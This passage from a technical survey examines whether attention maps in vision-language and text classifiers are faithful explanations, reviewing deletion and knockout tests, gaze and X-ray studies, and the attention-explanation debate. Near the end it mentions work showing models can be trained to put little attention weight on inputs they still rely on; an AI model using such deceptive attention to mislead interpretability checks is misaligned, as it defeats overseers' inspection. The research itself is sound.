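3. Find the path through the matrix that collects the most weight without ever going backwards in the text or the audio. This step is called dynamic time warping.
4. Read off where the path enters and leaves each word.

In a simplified version, each frame belongs to exactly one word. Suppose the first of two words has weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 over four frames, and the second has 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The total weight is highest, at 1.5, when each word gets two frames, so the boundary falls after the second frame, at 40 milliseconds.

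The choice of heads matters as much here as it does for images. Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025), in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, found that most of the 384 heads in Whisper medium were no use for timing words. They ranked the heads without using any human marks, by a score for the attention matrix $A$ of each head:

$$s(A) = \sum_k \|A_{k,\cdot}\|_2 + \sum_t \|A_{\cdot,t}\|_2$$

The first sum is large when each token concentrates its weight on a few frames. The second is large when the weight on each frame comes from a few tokens, as it should if the speaker says each word once. Yeh and colleagues kept the ten heads with the highest scores. They also fed the finished transcript back to the decoder letter by letter, which gives more rows and finer maps.

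The test used TIMIT, a collection of read English sentences with hand-marked speech sounds. The score, F1, combines the share of predicted boundaries that are correct with the share of true boundaries found. A predicted boundary counts as correct if it places the end of the right word within 50 milliseconds of the marked time.

| Source of the word times | F1 on TIMIT |
|---|---|
| Whisper's default set of heads | 41.2 |
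| All heads in the upper half of the decoder | 64.0 |
| Ten top-ranked heads, letter by letter | 80.7 |
| Best single head for each recording, letter by letter | 90.4 |
| Montreal Forced Aligner, a dedicated tool | 91.0 |

The 90.4 figure is an upper bound, because choosing the best head for each recording requires knowing the correct word times. It still shows that some of the model's attention weights contain accurate word times, even though nobody trained the model to align words.

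In *Where Words Begin and End*, Zolkepli (2026) trained Whisper to write each word's start and end times as tokens, using boundaries marked by people. Its word-boundary error on TIMIT was 11.6 milliseconds, against 18.2 for the best published system. It was also more precise than the Montreal Forced Aligner in every English test, and that aligner had beaten the attention-based times in Yeh and colleagues' comparison. For someone who only needs the times, a model trained to output them is therefore a better choice than attention weights.

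People's marks are not exact. Zolkepli cites a study of conversational English in which four transcribers agreed exactly on only 43 percent of word boundaries, and their placements differed by 26 milliseconds on average. Once a map matches the marks as closely as annotators match each other, a better score mostly reflects the annotators' habits. Agreement between annotators also needs to be measured for boxes and word links, since two people may disagree about whether "bird" includes its reflection in the water.

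### Where people look

A box shows where an object is, but people may need other parts of a picture to answer a question about it. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, showed people a blurred photograph, a question and its answer, and asked them to sharpen as few areas as possible with the mouse so that someone else could answer the question. The sharpened areas were nearly sufficient for a second group of people, who answered 78.7 percent of the questions correctly from the sharpened pictures and 80.0 percent from the originals.

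Das and colleagues ranked the 196 cells of each map by weight and computed the correlation between that ranking and the human one. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Map compared with the human maps | All questions | After removing centred human maps |
|---|---|---|
| Four maps from two attention models | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| A model of where people look without a task | 0.50 | −0.06 |
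| A fixed bright patch in the centre | 0.46 | |
| Another person's map | 0.62 | |

The models agreed only modestly with people, and a patch in the centre of every picture matched the human maps better than any of them did. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a centred map is a useful baseline alongside even weights. When Das and colleagues kept only the human maps that did not favour the centre, the attention models scored slightly higher than the model of free looking, whose earlier score had come mostly from favouring the centre.

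Das and colleagues chose rank correlation because sharpening or flattening the softmax does not change the ranks. Its drawback is that the order of a hundred cells with almost no weight affects the correlation as much as the order of a hundred important ones.

Current models predict human gaze much better than earlier ones, although their attention maps are not the best way to show this. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, September 2026) compared two VLMs with eye-tracking data on 4,887 scenes. Ten people had searched each scene for an object such as a bottle, and ten others had studied it for a memory test. Zhang gave the models similar instructions and asked them to write the coordinates of the places they would examine. For the attention maps, Zhang used the weights from either the object's name or the word "remember" in the prompt to the image tokens.

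| Correlation with human gaze | Qwen3-VL-32B, answers | Qwen3-VL-32B, attention | Gemma 4 26B, answers | Gemma 4 26B, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, object present | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Search, object absent | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Memory test, same scenes as the first row | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.13 |

The answers matched human gaze better than the attention maps did in every row, even though the maps had several advantages. Zhang used 54 pilot images to choose the layers, and for the search task chose them by how well their maps matched human gaze. Zhang also subtracted the weights from the rest of the prompt and blanked two corners where attention sinks collect.

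The attention maps changed with the task. Maps from the search prompt matched where searchers looked better than where people preparing for a memory test looked, and the reverse was true of maps from the memory prompt. When no bottle was present, people looked where a bottle was likely to be, so finding the object can't explain the agreement in those scenes.

The gap between answers and maps could exist even if the models used the places they wrote down, because the maps come from when the model read a word in the prompt, while the answers combine points from 20 responses. Maps from the coordinate tokens might match human gaze better, since the writing-stage heads mattered much more in Park and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-VL-8B, but Zhang did not test such maps.

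### Rewarding attention to regions the model names

Training attention towards boxes marked by people assumes that they know where the model should look. In their October 2026 paper, Berger and colleagues instead take the target from what the model writes. As Qwen3-VL-8B reasons about a picture, a separate program draws boxes around the objects mentioned in each observation, such as "there is a red car on the left". Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for correct answers and for attention to the boxes. The attention reward for one observation is the average weight inside the boxes divided by the largest weight in the image. The weights come from two heads in layer 22, which the researchers chose because a high reward in those heads was associated with correct answers.

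The resulting model averaged 64.3 over 25 benchmarks, compared with 63.5 for a model trained the same way without the attention reward. But on HallusionBench, which tests for hallucinations and visual illusions, it scored 55.7, lower than both the model trained without the reward (57.1) and the original Qwen model (63.2).

A model can earn this reward by moving its attention to the things it mentions or by mentioning things it already attends to. To tell which happened, Berger and colleagues ran the models from before and after this training stage on the same fixed set of written reasoning. The share of attention inside the boxes did not rise in the two rewarded heads, but it rose by a small but statistically significant amount when averaged over all heads in the layer. The text changed more, with the model's reasoning shrinking from 230 to 150 tokens on average and referring to larger regions.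 Berger and colleagues conclude that the model mainly adapted its text to its existing attention.

They also tried dividing by the average weight in the image instead of the largest. That version of the reward equals attention correctness divided by the score that even weights would get, so it rewards plausibility quite directly. The model trained with it averaged 63.2, slightly below the model with no attention reward. Part of the original reward's benefit may come from dividing by the largest weight, which a model can lower by taking weight away from a corner that has a lot of it. After training with the original reward, the two heads put less weight on the corners, but most of that weight moved to other parts of the border.

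### When agreement and disagreement are informative

Attention correctness depends only on the weights and the box, so later computation in the model can't affect it. If the 2015 captioner's gate were set to zero at the step for "bird", the decoder couldn't use any region at that step, but a score of 0.9 would not change. Alignment error rate and correlation with human gaze have the same limitation. All these scores can also be applied to maps from newer explanation methods, where they still measure plausibility.

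High agreement is even weaker evidence of use when someone has selected or trained the weights to produce it. A head that Garg and colleagues trained to align words will align them whether or not the translation depends on that head. Layers that Zhang picked for their fit to human gaze will tend to fit it on new pictures too. A high score is still a good reason to use such maps for finding objects, linking words or timing speech, where only the location matters.

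Disagreement between the map and the human marks is more informative when it forms a pattern. If the brightest patch is in the same corner for every photograph, a sink or a border effect is the likely cause. If every peak is one word away from the expected place, and a check has ruled out reading the wrong row, the hidden vectors may carry their neighbours' content. If the map is close to the human marks for nouns but not for verbs, the model may be using context that people did not mark.

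If the maps miss the marked regions on a particular kind of input, the model may have learned a shortcut, such as writing "bird" because the photograph shows the sea. For example, the maps for "bird" might fall on the bird in garden photographs but on the water in coastal ones, which would suggest a shortcut if the bright patch isn't an attention sink. Comparing more maps with more boxes cannot confirm the shortcut, but covering the water and checking whether the captioner still writes "bird" can.

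## How to test a map by removing parts of the input

Covering the water to see whether the captioner still writes "bird" tests a guess about one region. A deletion test extends this to a whole attention map by covering the regions with the highest weights and measuring how much the output changes. If the map is faithful, covering these regions should change the output more than covering other regions of the same size.

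### The test step by step

To test the map for one word of a caption:

1. Give the model the original photograph and the caption up to that word, and record the word's probability.
2. Divide the photograph into regions of equal size, such as the cells of the map's grid, and rank them by attention weight.
3. Cover the highest-ranked regions with grey or a blur, keep the earlier words the same, and record the probability of the same word again.
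4. Cover the next group of regions as well, and continue down the ranking.
5. Plot the probability against the share of the photograph covered, and compute the area under the curve.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with random regions of the same size, and average over many random orders.

Suppose the model gives "bird" a probability of 0.80, and one covers a tenth of the photograph at a time:

| Share of the photograph covered | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | Mean area |
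|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attention first | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Random order | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The mean area is the average of the two probabilities at the ends of each step, averaged over all steps. For attention, this is (0.79 + 0.74 + 0.50)/3, or 0.68. A lower area is better in a deletion test, so this map found regions that matter more than random ones.

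The shape of the curve provides information that its area doesn't. Covering the brightest tenth lowered the probability by only 0.02, and most of the drop came with the third group. The bird may be in that group, while the brighter cells are attention sinks. Or all three groups may show parts of the bird, so the probability stayed high until the last part was covered. Covering the third group alone would help distinguish between these explanations. If the probability falls to about 0.30, the first two groups hardly mattered.

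An insertion test starts with the whole photograph covered and uncovers the highest-ranked regions first. If the map is good, the word's probability rises quickly, so a larger area under the probability curve is better. Insertion mostly tests whether the regions are sufficient for the word, while deletion mostly tests whether they are necessary.

Some researchers measure the change in log probability instead. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) do this in *WISH*, a method for mapping the image regions behind each word of a VLM's output, while covering from 0 to 90 percent of the cells. On this scale, a fall from 0.80 to 0.30 counts the same as a fall from 0.04 to 0.015. Words that started with a low probability therefore affect an average over many captions more than they would with raw probabilities.

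### Tests of ordinary attention maps

*AnswerMap* (September 2026) tested attention in Qwen3-VL-4B on questions about photographs. For each question that the model answered correctly, the researchers divided the photograph into 64 cells, covered the eight that a map ranked highest and asked the question again. The table shows how often the answer changed. TextVQA asks about writing in photographs, and GQA asks about objects and how they relate to one another.

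| Method of choosing the eight cells | TextVQA, grey | TextVQA, blur | GQA, grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 19.3% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 18.3% | 19.6% | 4.2% |
| Attention rollout, which combines all layers | 9.5% | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Covering one cell at a time | 48.8% | 49.0% | 18.2% |
| AnswerMap | 53.4% | 54.0% | 22.4% |
| Random cells | 8.2% | 8.7% | 4.5% |
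| Random cells that no method had chosen | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.7% |

On TextVQA, the regions with the most attention mattered about twice as much as random ones, but most of what the answers depended on was outside them. On GQA, the regions with the most attention mattered no more than random ones.

The AnswerMap method divides the photograph into eight rows and eight columns. The model sees each row or column alone and answers whether it contains what the question is about. A cell's score is the probability of "yes" for its row times the probability of "yes" for its column. The deletion test also relies on the model's answers to altered photographs, which may give AnswerMap some advantage over attention. The comparison of attention with random cells does not have this problem.

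These results do not cover attention maps in general. The paper ran the deletion test on attention in only one model, using the layer whose map best matched the point the model gave when asked to locate something. The best layer scored only 0.38 on this match in Qwen3-VL-4B, where chance is 0.5, compared with 0.63 in Qwen3-VL-8B. The paper also tested a map made from localization heads chosen separately for each photograph, which did no better than random in the deletion test. But Kang and colleagues had already found that choosing heads this way worked less well than using the same heads for every image.

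Hutchinson and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in July 2026, reporting that a deletion test supported the faithfulness of their combined maps.

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) studied three older VLMs with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Masking the top-ranked 30 percent of image patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points. Masking 30 percent at random would also lower accuracy somewhat, so only part of this drop is evidence for the ranking. They also found almost no correlation (0.001) between how concentrated the attention was and whether the answer was correct.

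### A model with a trained visual grounder

*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, April 2026) found a much larger effect. It added a visual grounder, a small attention module, to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. As the model reasons, it writes down a detail to check. The grounder then gathers information about that detail from the image and returns it as 32 extra vectors.

On V\*, a set of questions about small details in photographs, the model's accuracy was 83.8 percent. Masking the regions that received the most attention from the grounder reduced it by 47.3 points, to 36.5 percent. Masking the same number of random regions reduced it by 6.1 points.

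Training helps explain the difference. When the model answered correctly, Zhu and colleagues also rewarded the grounder for matching a map from SigLIP, a separate model that relates images to text. This trained the grounder's attention to fall on relevant places, and covering a small object makes most questions about its details impossible to answer.

An object detector's box would probably pass the same test, even though the detector is not part of the model's computation. The 47-point drop is strong evidence that the model needed those regions, but it does not show that the information reached the answer through the grounder's attention. Testing that would require blocking that attention inside the model.

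### Chest X-rays

Attention has done poorly in tests on chest X-rays, where doctors might rely on a heat map to check a model's answer. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) covered each of an X-ray's 256 patches in turn and measured how much the model's preference for its answer fell. The correlation between these changes and the attention weights was between −0.05 and −0.17 in three versions of MedGemma, Google's medical VLM, and −0.12 in Qwen3-VL-8B, so patches with more attention tended to matter slightly less.

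On a second collection of X-rays, the MedGemma correlations were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06, so the safer conclusion is that attention had little relation to importance. LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, had a correlation of 0.14 on the first collection. But 99.1 percent of its answers were the same without the image, so there was almost no dependence on the image for a map to show.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also ran an insertion test, using a chest X-ray classifier as a positive control, a model on which the test should work. The classifier's map had an area of 0.690, compared with 0.666 for random regions. The difference was statistically reliable but only 0.024, and no VLM had a larger effect. Because the test barely separated the control's map from random regions, it can't establish much about worse maps.

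Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, reversed the order of the test. They first established which region an answer depended on and then checked whether each map found it. They started with yes-or-no questions about findings that experts had marked with boxes, and kept a question only if it passed three checks:

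- The model answered it correctly.
- The answer changed when an image-editing model removed the finding from the box.
- The answer stayed the same when the editing model changed the area outside the box.

The second check tests whether the box is necessary, and the third comes close to testing whether it is sufficient. Overlap with the box therefore gives some information about faithfulness here, not only about plausibility.

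They compared 11 existing methods on six VLMs. On one-word answers, the attention map's overlap with the box (the area the two share divided by the area they cover together) averaged 14.0 percent. Choosing a better brightness threshold for each model raised this to 25.3 percent. That is still poor, because boxes broad enough to nearly always contain the finding scored 27.7 percent. Their own method, which hides named parts of the chest and picks the one that lowers the answer's probability most when hidden, scored 37.9 percent.

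The checks make the box a better reference but leave few questions to test on. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only 2.3 percent of questions passed all three checks. The excluded questions include ones where the model relied on several places at once, and attention may do better or worse on those.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* that attention may be faithful for some inputs and not for others, even in the same model. According to *AnswerMap*'s summary of their results, often no attended region is necessary on its own. In such cases, a deletion test that covers one region at a time would find little effect, whether the model ignored those regions or had the same evidence in several of them.

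### When evidence is redundant

Suppose a photograph shows two birds. The model gives "bird" a probability of 0.80 with both visible, 0.78 with either one covered and 0.10 with both covered. Covering one region at a time gives each bird an importance of only 0.02. A deletion test, which covers them one after the other, shows a large drop at the second bird. In an insertion test, uncovering either bird alone raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.78. Redundant evidence is therefore a reason to cover regions in groups and to run both tests.

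The same problem affects large findings on X-rays. An enlarged heart covers many patches, so hiding one of the 256 leaves most of the evidence visible. This may partly explain Sadanandan and Behzadan's weak correlations.

The rest of the scene can also stand in for an object. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, asked VLMs whether a photograph contained a particular object, then hid that object:

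| Share of "yes" answers | Original photograph | Object's pixels blacked out | Whole box blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% |

Blacking out only the object's pixels leaves its outline, and a bird-shaped black patch is still evidence of a bird. Covering the object's whole bounding box removes the outline along with some of the surroundings. However, the object could still be behind the cover, so "yes" may be a reasonable guess if the scene is a baseball game and the question is about a glove. When Lan and colleagues replaced the object with an unrelated one, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "yes" 34 percent of the time. Replacement is therefore a useful check when the model still produces a word after the object it names is covered.

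In their tests, the models' preference for "yes" over "no" often weakened even when the answer stayed the same. *AnswerMap* counts changed answers, which misses such effects, but measuring the word's probability can detect them.

### The choice of fill

A photograph with grey squares looks unlike most of the model's training images, so the word's probability may fall because the picture is strange rather than because evidence is missing. Covering random regions with the same fill as a comparison helps correct for this, since it makes the picture about equally strange.

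The fill can also attract attention. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) studied heads that attend to annotations in the corners of chest X-rays. Covering the annotation with the image's average grey raised attention to the lungs 7.8-fold, but it also raised attention to the corner, because the grey patch stood out. When the researchers instead used inpainting, which fills the hole with texture that resembles the surroundings, attention to the corner fell in 158 of 200 images and attention to the lungs rose only 1.34-fold on average. Most of the 7.8-fold rise may therefore have come from the grey fill.

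Realistic filling may add new evidence or restore what one meant to remove. It also doesn't always work better. For Xiong and colleagues' method, overlap with the verified regions was 37.9 percent with black boxes and 32.3 percent when an image-editing model refilled the boxes.

Since no fill is reliably best, the control is to repeat the test with another one. A result that appears with grey but not with blur probably depends more on the fill than on the map. Attention's result on TextVQA hardly changed between grey and blur, and Sadanandan and Behzadan found no fill that produced a positive correlation on their main X-ray collection.

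One can also hide regions inside the model. *Learning to Look* (2026) compares painting over pixels with replacing the vectors for hidden patches by zeros or by their average, and with encoding only the visible part of the image. It matters whether one hides regions before or after the encoder. Lan and colleagues randomly removed 75 percent of the image tokens after the encoder and lost only about 3 points of accuracy in two models. They note that the encoder may already have copied information from the missing patches into the remaining tokens. Covering the pixels before encoding prevents this.

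### Choosing fair random regions

Any map looks good when compared with random regions that mostly fall on empty sky. In *AnswerMap*, removing the cells marked by last-layer attention changed 4.2 percent of GQA answers. This was more than the 2.7 percent for random cells that no method had chosen, but less than the 4.5 percent for random cells drawn from anywhere in the image. Drawing from anywhere is the stricter control, because excluding every cell that any map marked as important leaves many useful cells out of the comparison.

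*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) found a similar effect of position. Covering the marked finding changed 17.5 percent of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers and 33.5 percent of MedGemma-1.5-4B's. Among the vision-language models that used the image, a mask in the farthest corner changed 3 to 10 percent of answers, while one at an anatomically matched position changed 10 to 15 percent. Using the corner mask as the control would therefore overstate how much the answers depended on the finding.

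The shape of the covered region also matters, because the brightest cells in a map often form a clump. Covering a clump can hide a whole object, while covering the same number of scattered cells may leave every object recognizable. Moving the map's pattern of cells to another part of the photograph gives a comparison region of the same size and shape.

Another control compares a word's map with the maps for other words in the caption. Wahba and colleagues apply it to words such as "a" and "the". They cover the regions highlighted for the "a" in "a horse" and measure how much the probability of "horse" falls. They then subtract the average fall when they cover the regions highlighted for other such words in the caption. A map that is the same for every word scores zero, however important its regions are.

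To test the map for "bird", one would separately remove the regions highlighted by the maps for "bird", "water" and "body". If each removal lowers the probability of "bird" by the same amount, the maps may be highlighting the main subject of the photograph rather than anything specific to the word. Comparing the map only with random regions cannot reveal this, because removing the main subject will lower the probability more than removing random regions, whichever word's map is used.

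Covering the whole photograph once is also useful. If "water" stays almost as probable without the photograph, even a perfect map could not do well on that word. *AnswerMap* used this check to separate TextVQA questions that needed the image from those that did not. In Qwen3-VL-4B, covering the regions that its own map ranked highest changed 57.4 percent of the answers that needed the image and 22.0 percent of the others.

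### Scoring one word

A test of the map for "bird" should score only that word, not the whole caption. Suppose covering the bird lowers the probability of "bird" from 0.80 to 0.30 and leaves the probabilities of the other seven words in "A bird flying over a body of water" unchanged. The log-probability of "bird" falls by 0.98, but the average over the caption falls by only 0.12. Covering the lake might reduce the average more, by lowering the probabilities of "over", "body" and "water". If the test used the average, a map for "bird" that wrongly highlighted the lake would then score better than one that highlighted the bird.

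If the model writes a new caption for each covered photograph, it may write "A gull above the sea", which describes the same scene without using "bird" or "water". Keeping the original caption and recomputing the probability of each word avoids this problem. Xiong and colleagues do the same with the model's original answer, which takes only one run per covered region and removes the randomness of generating new text. If a word spans several tokens, its probability is the product of theirs.

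Recording the other words' probabilities separately is still useful. If covering the bird lowers "bird" but not "water", the effect is specific. If it lowers every word about equally, the cover may have disrupted the whole picture.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the tasks. Questions about a line of text or a small object depend on evidence in one place, so the model does much worse when that place is covered. GQA questions and X-ray findings may depend on larger areas, or on clues that also appear elsewhere in the image. This could help explain why attention beat random cells on TextVQA but not on GQA, even though both tests used the same model and the same way of making maps.

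It cannot be the whole explanation, because removing the cells chosen by AnswerMap changed 22.4 percent of GQA answers, five times as many as removing random cells. Some regions clearly mattered, but the attention weights did not identify them.

The studies also tested different kinds of attention. Zhu and colleagues used attention trained to fall on relevant regions, Hutchinson and colleagues combined attention from every head and layer, and *AnswerMap* took single-layer maps from a general VLM without correcting for sinks. *AnswerMap* attributes attention's poor results to these sinks. That is plausible, since sinks often outranked the object in Zhang and colleagues' maps of Qwen3-VL-8B. The extra weight that Berger and colleagues found at the image border would also put some of the covered cells in places that rarely matter.

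To check this explanation, one could remove the sinks from the maps, divide the weight at each position by its usual value, and rerun the GQA test on the same model with the same number of covered cells. If the corrected maps still did no better than choosing cells at random, sinks and the border effect could not be the main reason attention failed.

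## What happens when the weights themselves are changed

Covering part of a photograph changes the encoder's hidden vectors as well as the attention step. One can test whether a word depended on what the decoder received through attention by changing only the attention weights and keeping the photograph and its hidden vectors fixed.

Attention knockout sets chosen weights to zero and rescales the rest so they sum to one again. Other tests shuffle the weights among the positions, make them all equal, or search for very different weights that leave the output almost unchanged. The table shows each of these changes applied to the four-region example, where the regions' vectors score 3, −1, 0.5 and 0.05 for "bird".

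| Change | Bird | Sky | Water | Corner | Added to the logit for "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.399 | 0.147 | 0.054 | 0.399 | 1.10 |
| Bird blocked | 0 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.665 | −0.17 |
| Corner blocked | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0 | 1.80 |
| One shuffle (bird and sky swapped) | 0.147 | 0.399 | 0.054 | 0.399 | 0.09 |
| Even weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Found by search | 0.24 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 1.10 |

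Blocking the bird lowers the logit by 1.26, while blocking the corner, which had the same weight, raises it by 0.70. In this linear example, blocking a region lowers the logit if its vector scores above the current weighted average of 1.10 and raises it if the vector scores below. Blocking the bird lowers the logit by slightly more than the bird's own contribution of 1.20 because the freed weight goes to regions whose combined contribution is negative.

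The last row puts three quarters of the weight on the water and leaves the logit for "bird" unchanged, but this equality holds only for "bird". Suppose the water's vector would also add 4 to the logit for "lake" if it had all the weight, and the other vectors would add nothing. The original weights then add 0.22 to the logit for "lake" and the new ones add 3.04, so the decoder might no longer choose "bird". In the real captioner, the changed context vector also enters the LSTM's state and can alter later words.

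Bastings and Filippova report Grimsley and colleagues' objection that one cannot change attention in a deep network while keeping every other variable fixed. In the captioner, the hidden vectors stay fixed, but the remaining weights grow. Knockout therefore measures the combined effect of losing one region and reading more from the others. Blocking other regions with the same total weight is a useful control, as the corner shows.

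In a transformer, one sets the chosen scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which has the same effect as zeroing those weights and rescaling the rest. To test "bird", one stops the row that produced the word from attending to the image tokens on the bird, in the chosen heads and layers. If the word's probability hardly changes even when this is done in every layer, the model may still have used the bird, because the sky tokens or earlier caption words can carry information about it. Each set of positions needs its own run of the model, although gradients can give a faster estimate.

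### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019) argue in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which inputs matter, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both properties on models with a single attention step over the output of a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text in both directions. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, finding diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions.

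For each text, they kept the hidden vectors fixed, shuffled the weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. Many predictions barely changed, even when one word had most of the weight. For a review that called a film a waste of time, the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006.

They also searched for the most different weights that would keep the prediction within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the original. For one alternative set of weights $\alpha'$, the search is

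$$\max_{\alpha'}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha',\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12\sum_c\big|\hat y_c(\alpha')-\hat y_c(\alpha)\big|\le\epsilon$$

Here $\hat y_c$ is the probability of class $c$, and $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, 0.69, for weights that share no position. The JSD between the original weights in the table and those found by search is 0.38. Jain and Wallace often found alternative weights with a JSD close to the maximum. In the film review, the search moved the weight from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. They argued that a heat map attributing the prediction to "waste" is misleading if one attributing it to "was" fits the output equally well.

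The hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes were an exception, because changing the attention weights did change those predictions. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few telltale words decide these cases.

One reason for the general insensitivity may be that the hidden vectors are too similar. If all four regions had vectors scoring 1.10 for "bird", any set of weights would add 1.10. According to Bastings and Filippova, Mohankumar and colleagues found that the hidden vectors of such LSTMs were very similar. When Mohankumar and colleagues trained the vectors to differ more, removing the top-weighted words changed decisions more easily.

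In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used knockout instead. Their classifiers sorted questions into ten topics or predicted review ratings. In the main design, the last attention step assigns a weight to each sentence in a document, usually ten or fewer. They removed the sentence with the largest weight, rescaled the remaining weights and ran the classification layer again.

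Removing the sentence with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, and in most of the exceptions the two sentences had nearly equal weights. But on all four datasets, the decision stayed the same for at least 84 percent of documents. Redundancy explains part of this, as it did with the photograph of two birds. In a question about sport, several sentences may each be enough to identify the topic.

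To allow for redundancy, they removed items in ranked order until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with a random ranking, ranking by the gradient with respect to the weights, and ranking by the product of gradient and weight. Attention usually needed fewer removals than the random ranking. But in all 16 models whose encoder mixed information between neighbouring words or sentences, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

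In models that attend directly to words, the encoder strongly affected how soon decisions changed. They changed late with recurrent encoders, which can spread information over the whole text, sooner with convolutional encoders, which mix only nearby words, and soonest with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked words about as well as gradients did, or better. Much of the problem with recurrent encoders therefore seems to come from what the hidden vectors contain, rather than from the weights alone.

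### Whether the model could produce the alternative

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the search treats attention weights as numbers that can be set freely. A trained model computes them from the hidden vectors, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace's search finds alternative weights separately for each text, and no single model has to produce them all. They acknowledge that the model's attention parameters may make such weights unlikely.

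The search also has many weights to adjust, since a film review in their data has 179 words on average. A yes-or-no classifier reduces the weighted sum to one number, so it is unsurprising that other weights can produce nearly the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention may provide an explanation even if it is not the only one.

That reply works better for some uses of a map than for others. If either of two groups of words is enough for a prediction, a map of either group can be informative. But someone who reads a map as showing what the prediction depended on needs to know whether moving the weight would have changed the prediction.

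Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. One trains the classifier with even weights to see whether it needs attention at all. Another trains eight copies from different random starting points to see how much the weights normally vary. A third trains an adversary, a complete model that imitates the original's predictions while its own attention weights differ as much as possible. Its loss for each text is

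$$\tfrac12\sum_c\big|\hat y^{\,adv}_c-\hat y_c\big|-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha^{adv}\,\|\,\alpha)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the adversary's weights are from the original ones, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours a larger distance. The same parameters have to work for every text, so this method avoids the objection to the separate searches.

The remaining test gives the weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word independently of its neighbours. If the weights pick out informative words, they should improve the classifier's performance. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalize both false alarms and misses. SST and IMDb are collections of film reviews.

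| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ordinary attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, even weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| LSTM, adversary | 0.775 | 0.942 | 0.823 | 0.906 |
| Word by word, even weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word, its own attention | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word, ordinary LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
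| Word by word, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

With uniform attention weights, the LSTM did only slightly worse on SST and almost no worse on two sets of news articles that Jain and Wallace had also used. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news articles from their later tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". That is a fair reason not to draw general conclusions from those datasets. But heat maps for such classifiers are still poor evidence of what the model used, because it hardly needs the weights they show.

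Retraining the model from a different starting point changed the attention weights only a little on SST, but a lot on hospital notes without diabetes. For those notes, a very different set of weights is weaker evidence that something is unusual, because ordinary training already produces such differences.

The adversaries in the third row predicted as well as the ordinary models, although their weights differed from those of the ordinary models by 0.41 to 0.51 on average. On IMDb, a stronger setting produced a difference of 0.615, close to the maximum, while F1 stayed at 0.905. Wiegreffe and Pinter emphasize that the separate searches exaggerate how freely the weights can change, but their own results still confirm that a trained model can make nearly the same predictions with very different weights.

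The word-by-word classifier did better with the ordinary LSTM's weights than with its own, so those weights carry information about which words matter for the task. It did much worse with an adversary's weights on three of the four datasets. The adversaries' weights in this test differed more from the ordinary weights than those in the third row did. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention learns something meaningful that an adversary cannot easily replace. This supports using the weights to find informative words, but a word can help another classifier even if the LSTM did not rely on it.

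How easy it is to find alternative weights also depends on the training and the task. In *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), adding a training objective that tied hidden vectors more closely to their own words made the adversary's task harder. Different weights then changed the predictions more, except in one outlying result on the diabetes notes. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the trained adversary failed to find different weights for question answering and for judging how two sentences relate. This is a reason not to extend the results on simple classifiers to those tasks, although another search method might still find alternatives.

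Bastings and Filippova also cite work by Pruthi and colleagues showing that models can be trained to give little weight to inputs they still rely on.

### Whether gradients are a fair yardstick

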